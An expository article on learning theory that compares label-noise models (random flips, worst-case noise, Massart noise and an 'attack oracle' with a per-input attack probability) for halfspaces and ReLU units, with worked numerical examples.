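# Label corruption with an attack probability: how it differs from worst-case noise and Huber contamination

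## Learning from labels that may be wrong

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples paired with answers, called labels. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a diagnostic program learns from patients' records labeled with their test results. Some labels are wrong because a test gave a false result or an annotator rushed. Sometimes an adversary plants false labels, which is one form of data poisoning.

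Learning theory describes wrong labels through noise models, which specify which labels can be wrong and what a wrong label may look like. The models differ in how much control they give an adversary. In some, a biased coin flip for each label decides whether the adversary may change it. In others, the adversary chooses which labels to change, up to a fixed total. Comparing the models requires a few shared terms, many of which date from the 1980s.

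### Inputs, targets and the example oracle

An input x is a list of numbers describing one case, and its label y is the answer for that case. A target function f* determines the true label of every input, but the learner has no direct access to f*. It learns from an example oracle, an idealised source that draws a fresh x at random from an input distribution D at each call and returns it with a label.

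Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the set-up with a customs official learning to spot smugglers. Each traveller is one call to the oracle, and a thorough search supplies the label. After enough travellers, the official settles on a rule based on appearance and manner. The official might accept an error of up to ε = 0.2, and a probability of δ = 0.02 that an unrepresentative run of travellers leads to a rule with a larger error. Leslie Valiant proposed this standard, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in 1984.

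Suppose all labels are true, one of N candidate rules is right, and the official keeps any rule that agrees with all m examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with a random example with probability below 1−ε, so it agrees with all m with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If m = ln(N/δ)/ε, this bound equals δ/N, so the probability that the official keeps any rule with error above ε is at most δ. With 1,000 candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough.

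The running examples are two kinds of target function, halfspaces and ReLU units. A halfspace with weight vector w and threshold t labels x by the sign of w·x + t, so points on one side of a flat boundary get +1 and points on the other side get −1. A ReLU unit (rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks) gives x the numerical label max(0, w·x), which is zero on one side of a boundary and grows in proportion to w·x on the other. In both cases, w* is the true weight vector.

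Data are realizable when some function in the class being learned gives all the true labels exactly, though an adversary can still corrupt the labels the learner receives. Without such corruption, both running cases are manageable. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) recounts that efficient algorithms learn halfspaces from realizable data under any input distribution, but that label noise makes the general problem computationally intractable. For the ReLU unit, *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm* (Karmakar and Mukherjee, 2020) proved that a simple iterative method gets within ε of w* in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), provided that enough inputs fall where w*·x is positive. *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos, 2021) describes the same fitting task as efficiently solvable on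 realizable data but computationally hard under adversarial label noise.

### Three goals that come apart

Fitting the data is nearly the same as finding the truth when the labels are true, but not when some are wrong. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2022) gives a medical example in which the true label is whether a patient has a disease and the observed label is the result of an imperfect test. A program could predict the test results very well, including the false negatives, and still miss sick patients.

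Observed error measures a predictor against the labels that the oracle provides, and clean error measures it against the true labels. Clean error is the usual target. In Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1994), for example, the learner must approximate the true function even though it sees only noisy labels. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that work on agnostic noise, in which an adversary chooses the corruption, uses both measures. The lowest error a learner can guarantee under either measure is about the share of labels that the adversary may corrupt. To reach it for observed error, the learner need only pick the rule that fits the labels best, but for clean error its predictions must be partly random.

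A ReLU unit with a single input shows how far observed error and clean error can diverge. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let w* = 1, so that the true label of x is x itself. An adversary who may shift any label by up to 1 adds x to every label, so the learner sees 2x instead. The unit with w = 2 fits these labels perfectly and has zero observed error, but its clean error (the average squared difference from the true labels) is the average of x², or 1/3. The true unit has zero clean error and an observed error of 1/3. A learner that minimizes observed error will therefore choose w = 2 over w*, and more data will not help, because every new label will also be 2x.

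Karmakar and Mukherjee give this trick in general form. The adversary picks another weight vector and shifts each label to the value that vector would have produced. If no input is longer than r, no shift needs to exceed r times the distance between the true weight vector and the adversary's. Any algorithm that reliably recovers weights from uncorrupted data will then recover the adversary's weights. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) applies the argument beyond a single unit, to a class of small networks.

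The third goal is parameter recovery, which means finding w* itself. For a ReLU unit, this is at least as hard as achieving low clean error, because weights close to w* give predictions close to those of w*. The unit's output never changes faster than w·x does, so the squared clean error of a weight vector w is at most ‖w − w*‖² times the average of ‖x‖².

The converse fails. Suppose that 99% of inputs sit at the point (1, 0) and 1% at (0, 1), and compare the halfspaces with weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and threshold zero. They agree on the first point and differ on the second. Either one has a clean error of only 0.01 when the other is the truth, yet the two vectors are at right angles. To rule out cases of this sort, results on exact recovery assume that the inputs are well spread. Diakonikolas and colleagues use what is called an anti-concentration condition, and note that without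 some such condition exact recovery is impossible even with unlimited computation. (For a halfspace, recovery can in any case only mean the direction of w* and the position of the boundary, since multiplying w and t by the same positive number changes no label.)

Well-spread inputs restore much of the link between direction and error. If the inputs follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, and the boundary runs through its centre, tilting the boundary by 18 degrees mislabels 18/180 of the inputs, or 10%. The same tilt causes less error when the boundary is far from the centre. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) shows that the clean error from a small tilt is at most a constant times the angle times the height of the bell curve at the boundary, and this height falls very quickly as the boundary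 moves away from the centre.

### Random flips and chosen flips

The mildest noise model is uniform random label noise, also called random classification noise. The oracle draws x from its true distribution, then flips its label with probability η, which is the same for every input. Each flip is independent of the others. In the customs hall, a search occasionally misses contraband, or finds some that a stranger hid in an innocent traveller's luggage.

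Even this breaks the method of keeping only rules that agree with every example, since one wrong label can eliminate all the candidates. Angluin and Laird replace it with the rule that disagrees least often. To see why that works, take a rule with clean error e. It disagrees with the observed label when the rule is wrong and the label true, which has probability e(1−η), or when the rule is right and the label flipped, which has probability (1−e)η. Together:

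observed error = η + (1 − 2η)·e

As long as η is below one half, observed error increases linearly with clean error, so minimising observed error also minimises clean error. The true target has the lowest observed error. At η = 0.2, it disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a rule with clean error 0.1 disagrees with 26%.

Noise increases the number of examples needed because it shrinks the gap in observed error rate between good and bad rules by a factor of 1−2η. Angluin and Laird's argument requires 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²) examples. With 1,000 candidate rules, the official needs about 1,600 travellers at η = 0.2 and about 14,400 at η = 0.4, instead of 55. At η = 1/2, every label is equally likely to be right or wrong, so learning is impossible.

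For numerical labels, a close counterpart is noise that averages to zero at every input. The observed squared error is then the clean error plus the variance of the noise, so w* remains the best fit. Results for realizable single neurons carry over to such noise when its variance is bounded, according to *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024). Lee and Barber found that randomly flipping a small share of labels may even improve a linear classifier, because the flips keep its weights from growing without limit when the two classes separate perfectly.

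Uniform noise is not always the easy case, because which inputs are mislabelled can matter more than how many. If the boundary of a halfspace lies three standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, only 0.135% of inputs are truly negative. After 10% of all labels are flipped at random, about 10.1% of the labels are negative, and roughly one in 83 of those is genuine. Mazumdar and colleagues liken this flat noise to annotators who answer without looking, and contrast it with the noise of careful annotators, who err mostly on ambiguous cases near the boundary. Those mistakes can also outnumber the true negatives, but the mislabelled inputs lie near the boundary and so still indicate where it is. For a broad class of such noise, averaging the inputs that carry the rarer label finds the direction of w* with about as many examples as clean data would need.

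An adversary exploits that. The standard assumption is that the adversary knows the target function and the learning algorithm. In the model of Karmakar and colleagues, the corruption may also depend on all the data seen so far. For example, if inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is positive from 0.5 upwards, the target is a halfspace in one dimension. Random noise flips 10% of the labels across the whole interval, while an adversary with the same allowance flips every label between 0.5 and 0.6.

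| Threshold the learner picks | Clean error | Observed error, random flips | Observed error, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

Under random flips the true threshold wins comfortably. Under chosen flips the wrong threshold fits perfectly.

Learning is possible under uniform label noise at any rate below one half. Angluin and Laird contrasted this with a harsher model that Valiant proposed in 1985, in which an adversary has a fixed probability of choosing both the input and the label of each example. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for a very wide range of rule classes, no learner can reach error ε in Valiant's model if that probability is ε or higher.

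### The same amount of corruption, arranged differently

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart. By this measure, the random flips and the chosen flips in the table are equally severe, because each moves the distribution of labelled examples exactly 0.1 away from the clean one. The distance measures the amount of corruption but not how it is spread across the examples.

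A small distance between distributions also doesn't guarantee that their weight vectors are close. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when studying targets that change over time, in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. Unless the inputs are suitably spread, the weight vector can change a lot while the distribution barely changes. For example, on inputs split 99 to 1, the halfspaces with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have distributions of labelled examples that are 0.01 apart.

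A single corruption rate is therefore a poor description of an adversary. Noise models differ mainly in who decides which labels are open to corruption and in what may replace the true label. Under uniform random noise, chance decides which labels are corrupted, and the only possible replacement is the opposite label. Under worst-case label noise, the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, up to a total share η. Under the attack oracle, chance decides whether a label is open to corruption, and the adversary then decides what to do with it. A wrong yes-or-no label can only be the opposite one, but for numerical labels it matters a great deal whether the adversary may write in any number or only shift the true value by a bounded amount.

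## The attack oracle: who does what, and in which order

Two 2020 papers, one by Karmakar and colleagues and one by Karmakar and Mukherjee, introduced the attack oracle to study how ReLU units and small networks learn from poisoned labels. They started from the causative attack model, in which a defender collects clean examples and an attacker mixes in corrupted ones, say 100 for every 1,000. The attack oracle instead corrupts labels as the learner asks for them, without adding examples. It may corrupt any share of the labels, even all, but only by a limited amount.

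The idea of giving an adversary a fixed chance to corrupt each example goes back at least to Valiant's 1985 model. Massart noise caps the probability that a yes-or-no label is wrong. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) credits Sloan with observing in 1988 that this amounts to letting an adversary control a randomly drawn share of the labels. Karmakar and Mukherjee present their result for numerical labels as the counterpart of work on halfspaces under Massart noise.

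### One round of the game

The input distribution D, the target function f with its weight vector w*, the attack probability β and the distortion bound θ stay fixed throughout. The attack probability assigns each input x a number β(x) between 0 and 1. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner draws a batch of inputs from D and sends them to the oracle.
2. For each input x, the oracle flips a separate coin that comes up 1 with probability β(x) and 0 otherwise.
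3. Where the coin shows 0, the oracle returns the true label f(x).
4. Where it shows 1, the adversary picks a shift ξ between −θ and θ, and the oracle returns f(x) + ξ.
5. The learner updates its weight vector, and the next round begins.

The shift ξ is the adversary's only free choice. It may depend on w* and on all the data so far, and it need not follow any probability distribution. It may also be zero, since a coin that comes up 1 permits an attack but doesn't require one. The learner sees the inputs and the returned labels but not the coins or the shifts.

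The attack in Karmakar and Mukherjee's simulations is much weaker than the rules permit. When the coin permits an attack, the adversary adds θ to the label at an even position in the batch and subtracts θ at an odd position. These shifts don't depend on w* or the past, and with an even batch size they average to zero at every input, so w* remains the best fit.

### A batch of four inputs

Let the inputs be uniform between −2 and 2, and let the target be a ReLU unit with w* = 1, so the true label is max(0, x). Take θ = 0.5 and β(x) = |x|/4, so the inputs farthest from zero are the most likely to be attacked. The adversary wants the learned weight to be too large.

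| Input x | β(x) | Coin | True label | Shift ξ | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Suppose the learner already has the right weight, w = 1, and uses a step size of s = 0.2. Karmakar and colleagues call their algorithm Neuro-Tron. For a single ReLU unit, its simplest form is:

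new w = w + s · average of (y − max(0, w·x))·x

With true labels, every term would be zero and w would stay at 1. With the labels in the table, the four terms are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.375, so w moves to 1.075. Both shifts increase w because each has the same sign as its input.

Karmakar and Mukherjee's algorithm uses only labels above θ. An attack can't raise a true label of zero above θ, so these labels must come from inputs with w*·x > 0, where the unit outputs w*·x. On those inputs the task is ordinary linear regression, and the update uses y − w·x. Here the algorithm keeps the labels 2.5 and 1 and ignores −0.5. The terms sum to 1, which averages to 0.25 over the batch of four, and w moves to 1.05.

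Neither update contains the attack probability β, although Karmakar and Mukherjee list it among their algorithm's inputs. The distortion bound appears only in their update, as the cut-off. However, the step size that comes with a guarantee depends on both. The formulas for this step size use moments of β, such as the averages of β(x)·‖x‖ and β(x)·‖x‖³, which give extra weight to attacks on inputs with large norms. In this example, with batches of four, Karmakar and colleagues' formula requires a step size below 0.625 without attacks and below 0.375 under β(x) = |x|/4.

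A learner who doesn't know β can use an upper bound on it, as long as the guarantee's conditions hold at that bound. An adversary that can attack more often can imitate one that can attack less often by randomly skipping some of its chances, so any guarantee against the first also covers the second.

### What the adversary may write

With yes-or-no labels, the adversary only decides whether to flip the label. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the Massart oracle as giving the adversary, with a fixed probability, the option to make the label wrong. If that probability is 0.3, the adversary can produce any flip rate from 0 to 0.3 at each input by choosing how often to use the option.

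The other variation keeps numerical labels but drops θ, so the adversary can change a label to any number. If the adversary in the table had added a million to the first label instead of 0.5, the Neuro-Tron update would have moved w from 1 to about 100,000. A rule that averages raw labels has no protection against this, however small β is.

*Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) studies a player who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. In each round, an adversary attacks with a certain probability and may then report any payoff. The player judges each option by the median of its reported payoffs, which offers protection as long as the attack probability stays below a constant threshold. The player's total loss from poor choices then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds,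 which is the best possible rate even without attacks.

### Fresh coins and lasting corruption

Suppose a learner can request the label of the same input x any number of times, as a bandit player can retry the same option, and the oracle flips a fresh coin for each request. If β(x) is below one half, the learner can recover f(x) exactly.

The adversary can falsify only those replies whose coin came up 1. If fewer than half of the coins did, more than half of the replies equal f(x). The majority answer is then f(x) for yes-or-no labels, and the median is f(x) for numerical ones. The size of the false values makes no difference, so this works without any bound θ. It also makes no difference how cleverly the adversary coordinates its replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent coin flips strays from its expected value, the probability that at least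 half of r coins come up 1 is at most:

e^(−r(1 − 2β(x))²/2)

Requesting each label 2·ln(L/δ)/(1 − 2β)² times is enough to restore L labels with a total failure probability of at most δ, where β is the largest attack probability among them. For 1,000 labels and δ = 0.02, that means 61 requests per label at β = 0.2 and 541 at β = 0.4, after rounding up to an odd number to avoid ties.

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) uses the same count for a different task, in which an algorithm asks people whether they would accept a proposed lottery and some answers flip at random. Its result excludes strategic answers. The attack oracle's false answers are strategic, but the argument above requires only that the coin flips be independent.

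Taking the mean of the replies would not work. If the true label is 2 and three of nine replies come back as 2.5, the median is 2 but the mean is about 2.17. More requests won't remove this bias if the adversary keeps shifting replies in the same direction.

The limit of one half is sharp. In the running example β(2) = 0.5, so an adversary who answers 2.5 whenever possible makes 2 and 2.5 equally common. The replies would have the same distribution if the true label were 2.5 and the adversary answered 2 whenever possible, so no number of requests is enough to distinguish the two cases. Just below the limit, recovery is possible but slow. At x = 1.9, where β(x) = 0.475, restoring a single label with δ = 0.02 takes about 3,130 requests.

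All this fails if the oracle flips one coin per input and then always repeats its first answer. If that answer is a false label, asking again returns the same false label. Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, study this as persistent noise, with random rather than adversarial flips. They consider it the more realistic assumption for learners that choose their own inputs, because they could otherwise remove the noise by repeating queries.

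Persistence also sets a lower bound on the failure probability δ. With eight possible inputs and a flip rate of 0.2, the probability that every label is permanently wrong is 0.2⁸, or about 2.6 in a million. The learner then receives the same data as if the opposite function were true and no labels were corrupted. With a fresh coin flip for each request, the learner can make the failure probability arbitrarily small by making enough requests.

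Crowdsourcing gives one reason to assume persistence. According to *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016), earlier experiments found that repeating a question and taking the majority answer cut errors by only about 20%. Workers often look up the answer in the same place, so if that source is wrong, many of them will be wrong too. For the same reason, *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) assumes an oracle that never changes its answer, and it gives the first result of a Google search as the shared source.

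The distinction between persistent and independent noise often makes no difference to a learner that only draws inputs at random. Jackson and colleagues point out that if a sample almost never contains the same input twice, an algorithm that works under independent noise also works under persistent noise. The algorithms in the two 2020 papers request one label for each input they draw. If D is continuous, as in the batch above, no input repeats, so the learner couldn't tell which kind of noise it faces. It has to pool evidence from different inputs, whose coins are independent under either rule.

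### Who picks the labels, and when

Seeing a label's coin before choosing the shift gives the adversary no advantage. The shift takes effect only if the coin shows 1, so the adversary can commit in advance to the shift it would choose in that case. Seeing the coins for the whole batch at once helps a little, because the adversary can then coordinate its shifts. Karmakar and colleagues' proof covers this case too, because it treats every permitted shift as if it had the full size θ.

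Letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt is a much bigger change. The clearest demonstration comes from p-tampering, a model with no false labels, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) analyse in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*. Each example again has its own coin, which comes up 1 with the same probability p. If it comes up 1, the adversary may replace the whole example, including the input, based on the earlier examples but not the later ones. The replacement must have a correct label, whereas the attack oracle keeps the input and allows a false label.

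In the customs hall from the previous section, a p-tampering adversary could keep sending the same traveller through, with an honest search each time. The repeated searches add no information, but they never rule out the true rule. The travellers the adversary didn't tamper with are still a fair sample, and any rule that fits all the examples must fit those. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this argument to prove that learning from realizable data remains possible under p-tampering for every p below 1, essentially whenever it is possible without attacks.

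For the official's 1,000 candidate rules, 55 honest examples were enough. When p = 0.5, 200 travellers almost certainly supply that many, because the probability that fewer than 60 of them are untouched is less than one in a hundred million. If the adversary could instead falsify yes-or-no labels half the time, the official would learn nothing from any number of travellers.

Now replace the coin with a budget: the adversary may substitute up to a share p of the examples and chooses which ones. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of traveller, p is 0.1, and two candidate rules differ only on the twentieth kind. The adversary watches the queue and swaps every traveller of kind 20 for one of kind 19, with all labels still true, which uses about half of its budget. The official never sees kind 20 and has to guess between the two rules, with a 50% chance of a 5% error, however long the queue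 is.

If the adversary must choose which positions in the training sample to corrupt before seeing the examples there, the attack fails. The examples in the other positions are still a fair sample, and Mahloujifar and colleagues show that learning succeeds again. The adversary has the same budget as when it sees the examples first, and only the order of the moves differs.

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about adversaries who may use false labels. Under malicious noise, Valiant's 1985 model, each example is open to replacement with probability η. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the entire sample before choosing which examples to replace, and the number of replacements follows the same distribution. A learner with unlimited computing power can reduce its error to a constant multiple of η in either case.

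For efficient algorithms that must work for every input distribution, malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent, apart from some extra error. If the algorithm only needs to work for a single known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Cryptographers commonly assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, an efficient algorithm can solve some learning problems under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on the same problems under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate.

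The algorithm on the favorable side of that gap exploits contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples must come from the adversary, which reveals something about where the adversary is attacking. Blanc and colleagues show that the gap shrinks to a factor of about two in the noise rate for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs.

These gaps come mainly from the adversary's power to choose which examples to corrupt, and much less from seeing the sample first. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it with adversaries that must commit to a plan before it is drawn. A learner can cancel the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting a much larger one and running its algorithm on a random subset. The larger sample grows roughly as the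 fourth power of the original size, and the paper proves that some tasks require a polynomial increase. But an adversary that commits early can still plan to corrupt every example in a chosen region, up to its total budget. Under the attack oracle, it can do that only where β(x) = 1.

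## What the attack probability measures

The attack probability β(x) is only an upper bound on the error rate at x, because the adversary may return the true label even when the coin permits an attack. If the average attack probability is 0.1, the adversary can corrupt about 10% of labels, so the share of wrong labels can be anything from zero to about 10%.

Counting wrong labels gives only a lower limit on β. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 labels against the truth and finds 40 wrong. The average attack probability is unlikely to be far below 0.04, but it could be much higher. An adversary with β(x) = 0.04 everywhere who falsifies a label at every opportunity produces about 40 wrong labels, and so does one with β(x) = 1 who falsifies only one label in 25. An adversary with β(x) = 1 could also answer truthfully throughout the audit and falsify every label afterwards.

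The number of wrong labels isn't a reliable measure of damage either, at least when the adversary may change inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues analyse p-resetting, a restricted form of p-tampering in which the adversary gets, with probability p for each example, the choice to keep it or replace it with a fresh, correctly labelled draw from the same distribution. By replacing examples that would help the learner and keeping those that wouldn't, the adversary can still make failure more likely. If a deterministic learner has a 2% chance of missing its accuracy target and p = 0.5, the attack raises that chance to nearly 3% (for a target stricter by 1%). An adversary free to choose any correctly labelled replacement raises it to about 3.9%.

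### How many labels are open to attack

For given inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the number of permitted attacks is the number of coins that show 1. The coins are independent, so this number has:

mean = Σβ(xᵢ)  and  variance = Σβ(xᵢ)(1 − β(xᵢ))

With n = 1,000 and β(x) = 0.1 for every input, the number of permitted attacks has a mean of 100, a variance of 90 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. It falls between 80 and 120 about 97% of the time.

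If β varies, the number of inputs open to attack also depends on how many land where β is high. But a single random input is open to attack with probability equal to the average of β, wherever the high values lie. Over random samples, the number open to attack therefore has the same binomial distribution for every β with the same average, so even a learner who could see this number would learn nothing from it about which inputs are most exposed.

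### Four profiles with the same average

The function β is called the attack profile. The table compares four profiles with an average of 0.1. The standard deviations are for 1,000 fixed inputs, where the fraction in the exposed part exactly equals that part's probability. The last column assumes yes-or-no labels and an adversary who gives the wrong label whenever possible.

| Attack probability | Maximum | Standard deviation of permitted attacks | Labels in the exposed part |
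|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all inputs | 0.1 | 9.5 | 90% true |
| 0.2 on half the inputs | 0.2 | 8.9 | 80% true |
| 0.5 on a fifth | 0.5 | 7.1 | 50% true |
| 1 on a tenth | 1 | 0 | all false |

At an attack probability of 0.1 or 0.2, a true label is more likely than a false one at every input, so a majority vote over repeated requests still works if corruption is independent across requests.

When the attack probability is 0.5, the adversary can turn the exposed labels into coin flips. In the earlier example with x uniform between 0 and 1 and a true threshold of 0.5, suppose the exposed fifth lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The adversary can make labels there positive half the time on both sides of the true threshold, so every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits equally well.

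Where β(x) = 1, the adversary can make the false labels consistent. If the exposed tenth of inputs lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the adversary can repeat the chosen flips from that example, which fit a threshold of 0.6 perfectly. This profile covers half as many inputs as the one with β(x) = 0.5, but the attack is harder to notice because the labels don't contradict one another as coin-flip labels do.

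If the average of β(x) is 0.1, then β(x) can be 0.5 or more, enough to make the label a coin flip, on at most a fifth of the inputs. This follows because the average is at least t·q when β(x) is at least t on a share q of the inputs, so q is at most 0.1/0.5. A high maximum, however, can occur with almost no corruption overall. If β(x) = 1 on one input in a million and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is as high as possible, but the average is 0.000001. Worst-case label noise in effect limits the average, while Massart noise and Huber contamination confined to labels limit the maximum.

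### Why attacks on large inputs count for more

Clean error in classification counts every mislabelled input equally, whatever its size. Regression doesn't, as a straight line through the origin shows. Let the true label be w*·x for a single number x, and let ξ be the shift in the label, which is zero if there is no attack. With unlimited data, the line with the smallest average squared error has slope:

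w = w* + E[ξ·x] / E[x²]

Shifting a label changes w in proportion to x. To push w up as far as possible, the adversary adds θ to the label when x is positive and subtracts θ when x is negative, whenever it can attack. The resulting error in w is θ·E[β(x)|x|] / E[x²]. This error depends on an average of β weighted by |x|, so an attack at x = 2 counts 20 times as much as one at x = 0.1.

For inputs uniform between −2 and 2, the four profiles give these values of E[β(x)|x|], depending on whether the exposed inputs are those farthest from zero or those nearest to it:

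| Attack probability | Farthest inputs exposed | Nearest inputs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all inputs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 on half the inputs | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 on a fifth | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1 on a tenth | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The two versions of the last profile have the same average and maximum, but the error in w is 19 times as large in one as in the other. With θ = 0.5, it is about 0.071 when the farthest tenth is exposed and about 0.004 when the nearest tenth is.

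When x has many coordinates, the corresponding quantity is E[β(x)|u·x|], where u is a unit vector. It measures how hard the adversary can push the weights in the direction u. The simpler average E[β(x)‖x‖] is at least as large for every u, so it can replace the directional one in an upper bound. Karmakar and colleagues do this in their proof, where u points from w* to the current weights.

The replacement can be much larger than the original quantity. If β is constant and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 500 dimensions, E[β(x)‖x‖] is about 28 times E[β(x)|u·x|]. The replacement also doesn't show which weights the adversary can affect most. Suppose the coordinates are independent, and β(x) = 1 on the tenth of inputs whose first coordinate is farthest from zero and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can then push the first weight about 2.6 times as hard as any other.

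Averages with higher powers of ‖x‖ also appear in the analysis, because random variation in the update depends on the square of the update's length. In Karmakar and colleagues' bound, using batches of b examples divides the terms with E[β(x)‖x‖²] and E[β(x)‖x‖³] by b, but a term with E[β(x)‖x‖] remains however large the batch is.

Karmakar and Mukherjee count only attacks on inputs with w*·x > 0, since their algorithm ignores the rest. Their bound on the error in the weights is proportional to θ times E[β(x)‖x‖] over those inputs. They point out that this bound goes to zero as the maximum attack probability does. By their formula, it also goes to zero whenever the expectation does, even if β(x) stays at 1 on a shrinking set of inputs. In their simulations, every input has the same attack probability, and the recovery error rises gradually as that probability increases. The simulations therefore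 don't test how the error depends on which inputs are attacked.

Neither paper establishes the best possible accuracy for a given profile. Their proofs that the guarantees are nearly optimal cover only the case β(x) = 1 for every input, and Karmakar and colleagues list the general case as an open question.

Large inputs also matter when the learner minimises absolute rather than squared errors. In *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, Karmalkar and Price (2018) let an adversary choose a share of the labels and replace them with any numbers. For normally distributed inputs, the method recovers w* if that share is below about 0.239. The worst adversary corrupts the examples with the largest |u·x| for some direction u. The top 23.9% of examples account for half the total of |u·x|, so a larger corrupted share can outweigh the remaining examples.

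Under the attack oracle, the same argument works if E[β(x)|u·x|] is less than half of E[|u·x|] for every u. A constant β satisfies this condition if it is below one half. This limit is more than twice the share of corrupted examples that the method tolerates when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt.

### The examples that escape attack

Suppose a learner could identify and discard every example whose coin showed 1. The remaining labels would all be true, but the remaining inputs might not be typical. Let p(x) be the density of the input distribution. The oracle draws x and leaves it unattacked with density (1 − β(x))·p(x). Dividing by the overall probability of escape gives:

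density of unattacked inputs = (1 − β(x))·p(x) / (1 − average attack probability)

The inputs of unattacked examples have distribution p(x) only if β is constant, except on inputs with probability zero. If β(x) is 0.2 on half the inputs and 0 elsewhere, that half makes up 44% of the unattacked examples. If β(x) is 0.5 on a fifth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, that fifth makes up 11% of them. If β(x) is 1 on a tenth of the inputs, none of the unattacked examples come from that tenth.

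A rule's error on the unattacked examples can therefore be lower than its clean error. If the maximum attack probability is below 1, the formula limits the difference:

clean error ≤ error on unattacked examples × (1 − average) / (1 − maximum)

For the profile with β(x) = 0.5 on a fifth of the inputs, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A rule that errs on 1% of the unattacked examples has a clean error of at most 1.8%, which it reaches if all its mistakes are in the exposed fifth. If β(x) = 1 on a tenth, there is no such limit, because the rule could be wrong on the entire tenth without making any mistakes on the unattacked examples.

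A learner who knows β can correct the bias by giving each unattacked example a weight of 1/(1 − β(x)). *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) derives this kind of correction for samples in which some examples are more likely to appear than others. The correction is exact if the learner knows the selection probabilities and every possible example has some chance of selection. Where β(x) = 1, no unattacked examples remain to reweight. Where β(x) is just below 1, the correction is fragile because the weights are large. At β(x) = 0.99, for example, each unattacked example has a weight of 100.

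Real learners can't see the coins, so they must guess which labels are true. Neural network researchers study this problem as instance-dependent label noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the input. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that dropping ambiguous examples changes the distribution of inputs. To correct for this, it chooses weights so that the averages of certain features match those of the full data set. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Dynamic Distribution Calibration* (2022) finds that the examples left after such filtering are too uniform. It fits a bell curve to the features of each class, widens the curve, and trains on extra points drawn from it.

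### When each sample has a known rate

The bias arises because the attack probability depends on the input. It disappears if the probability depends on the source of the example instead. Suppose two hospitals send records of similar patients, but one is less careful. Discarding that hospital's records leaves fewer examples, but they still represent the same population.

Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, study this situation for labels that flip at random. The learner has several piles of examples and knows the noise rate of each. Adding a noisier pile reduces the effect of chance but raises the average noise, so it is best to use the cleanest piles up to some cutoff. In one simulation, 12 piles had noise rates from 0.1% to 50%, and the noisier piles were larger. The paper's rule kept the eight cleanest, which held 3,670 of the 15,170 examples.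 The resulting classifier had an error of 1.8%, the lowest of any cutoff.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, replace random flips with an adversary. Sample i has its own coin, which comes up 1 with a known probability λᵢ, and the adversary may then replace the entire sample. The main quantity in their results is:

f(λ, k) = minimum over t of k / #{i : λᵢ ≤ t} + t²

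Here #{i : λᵢ ≤ t} is the number of samples whose rate is at most t. The first term is the error due to chance, which falls as the learner uses more samples. The second term is the squared bias that an adversary can cause, which doesn't fall with sample size. For the mean of a distribution confined to a ball of radius r, the lowest expected squared error that any method can guarantee is r²·f(λ, 1), up to a constant factor.

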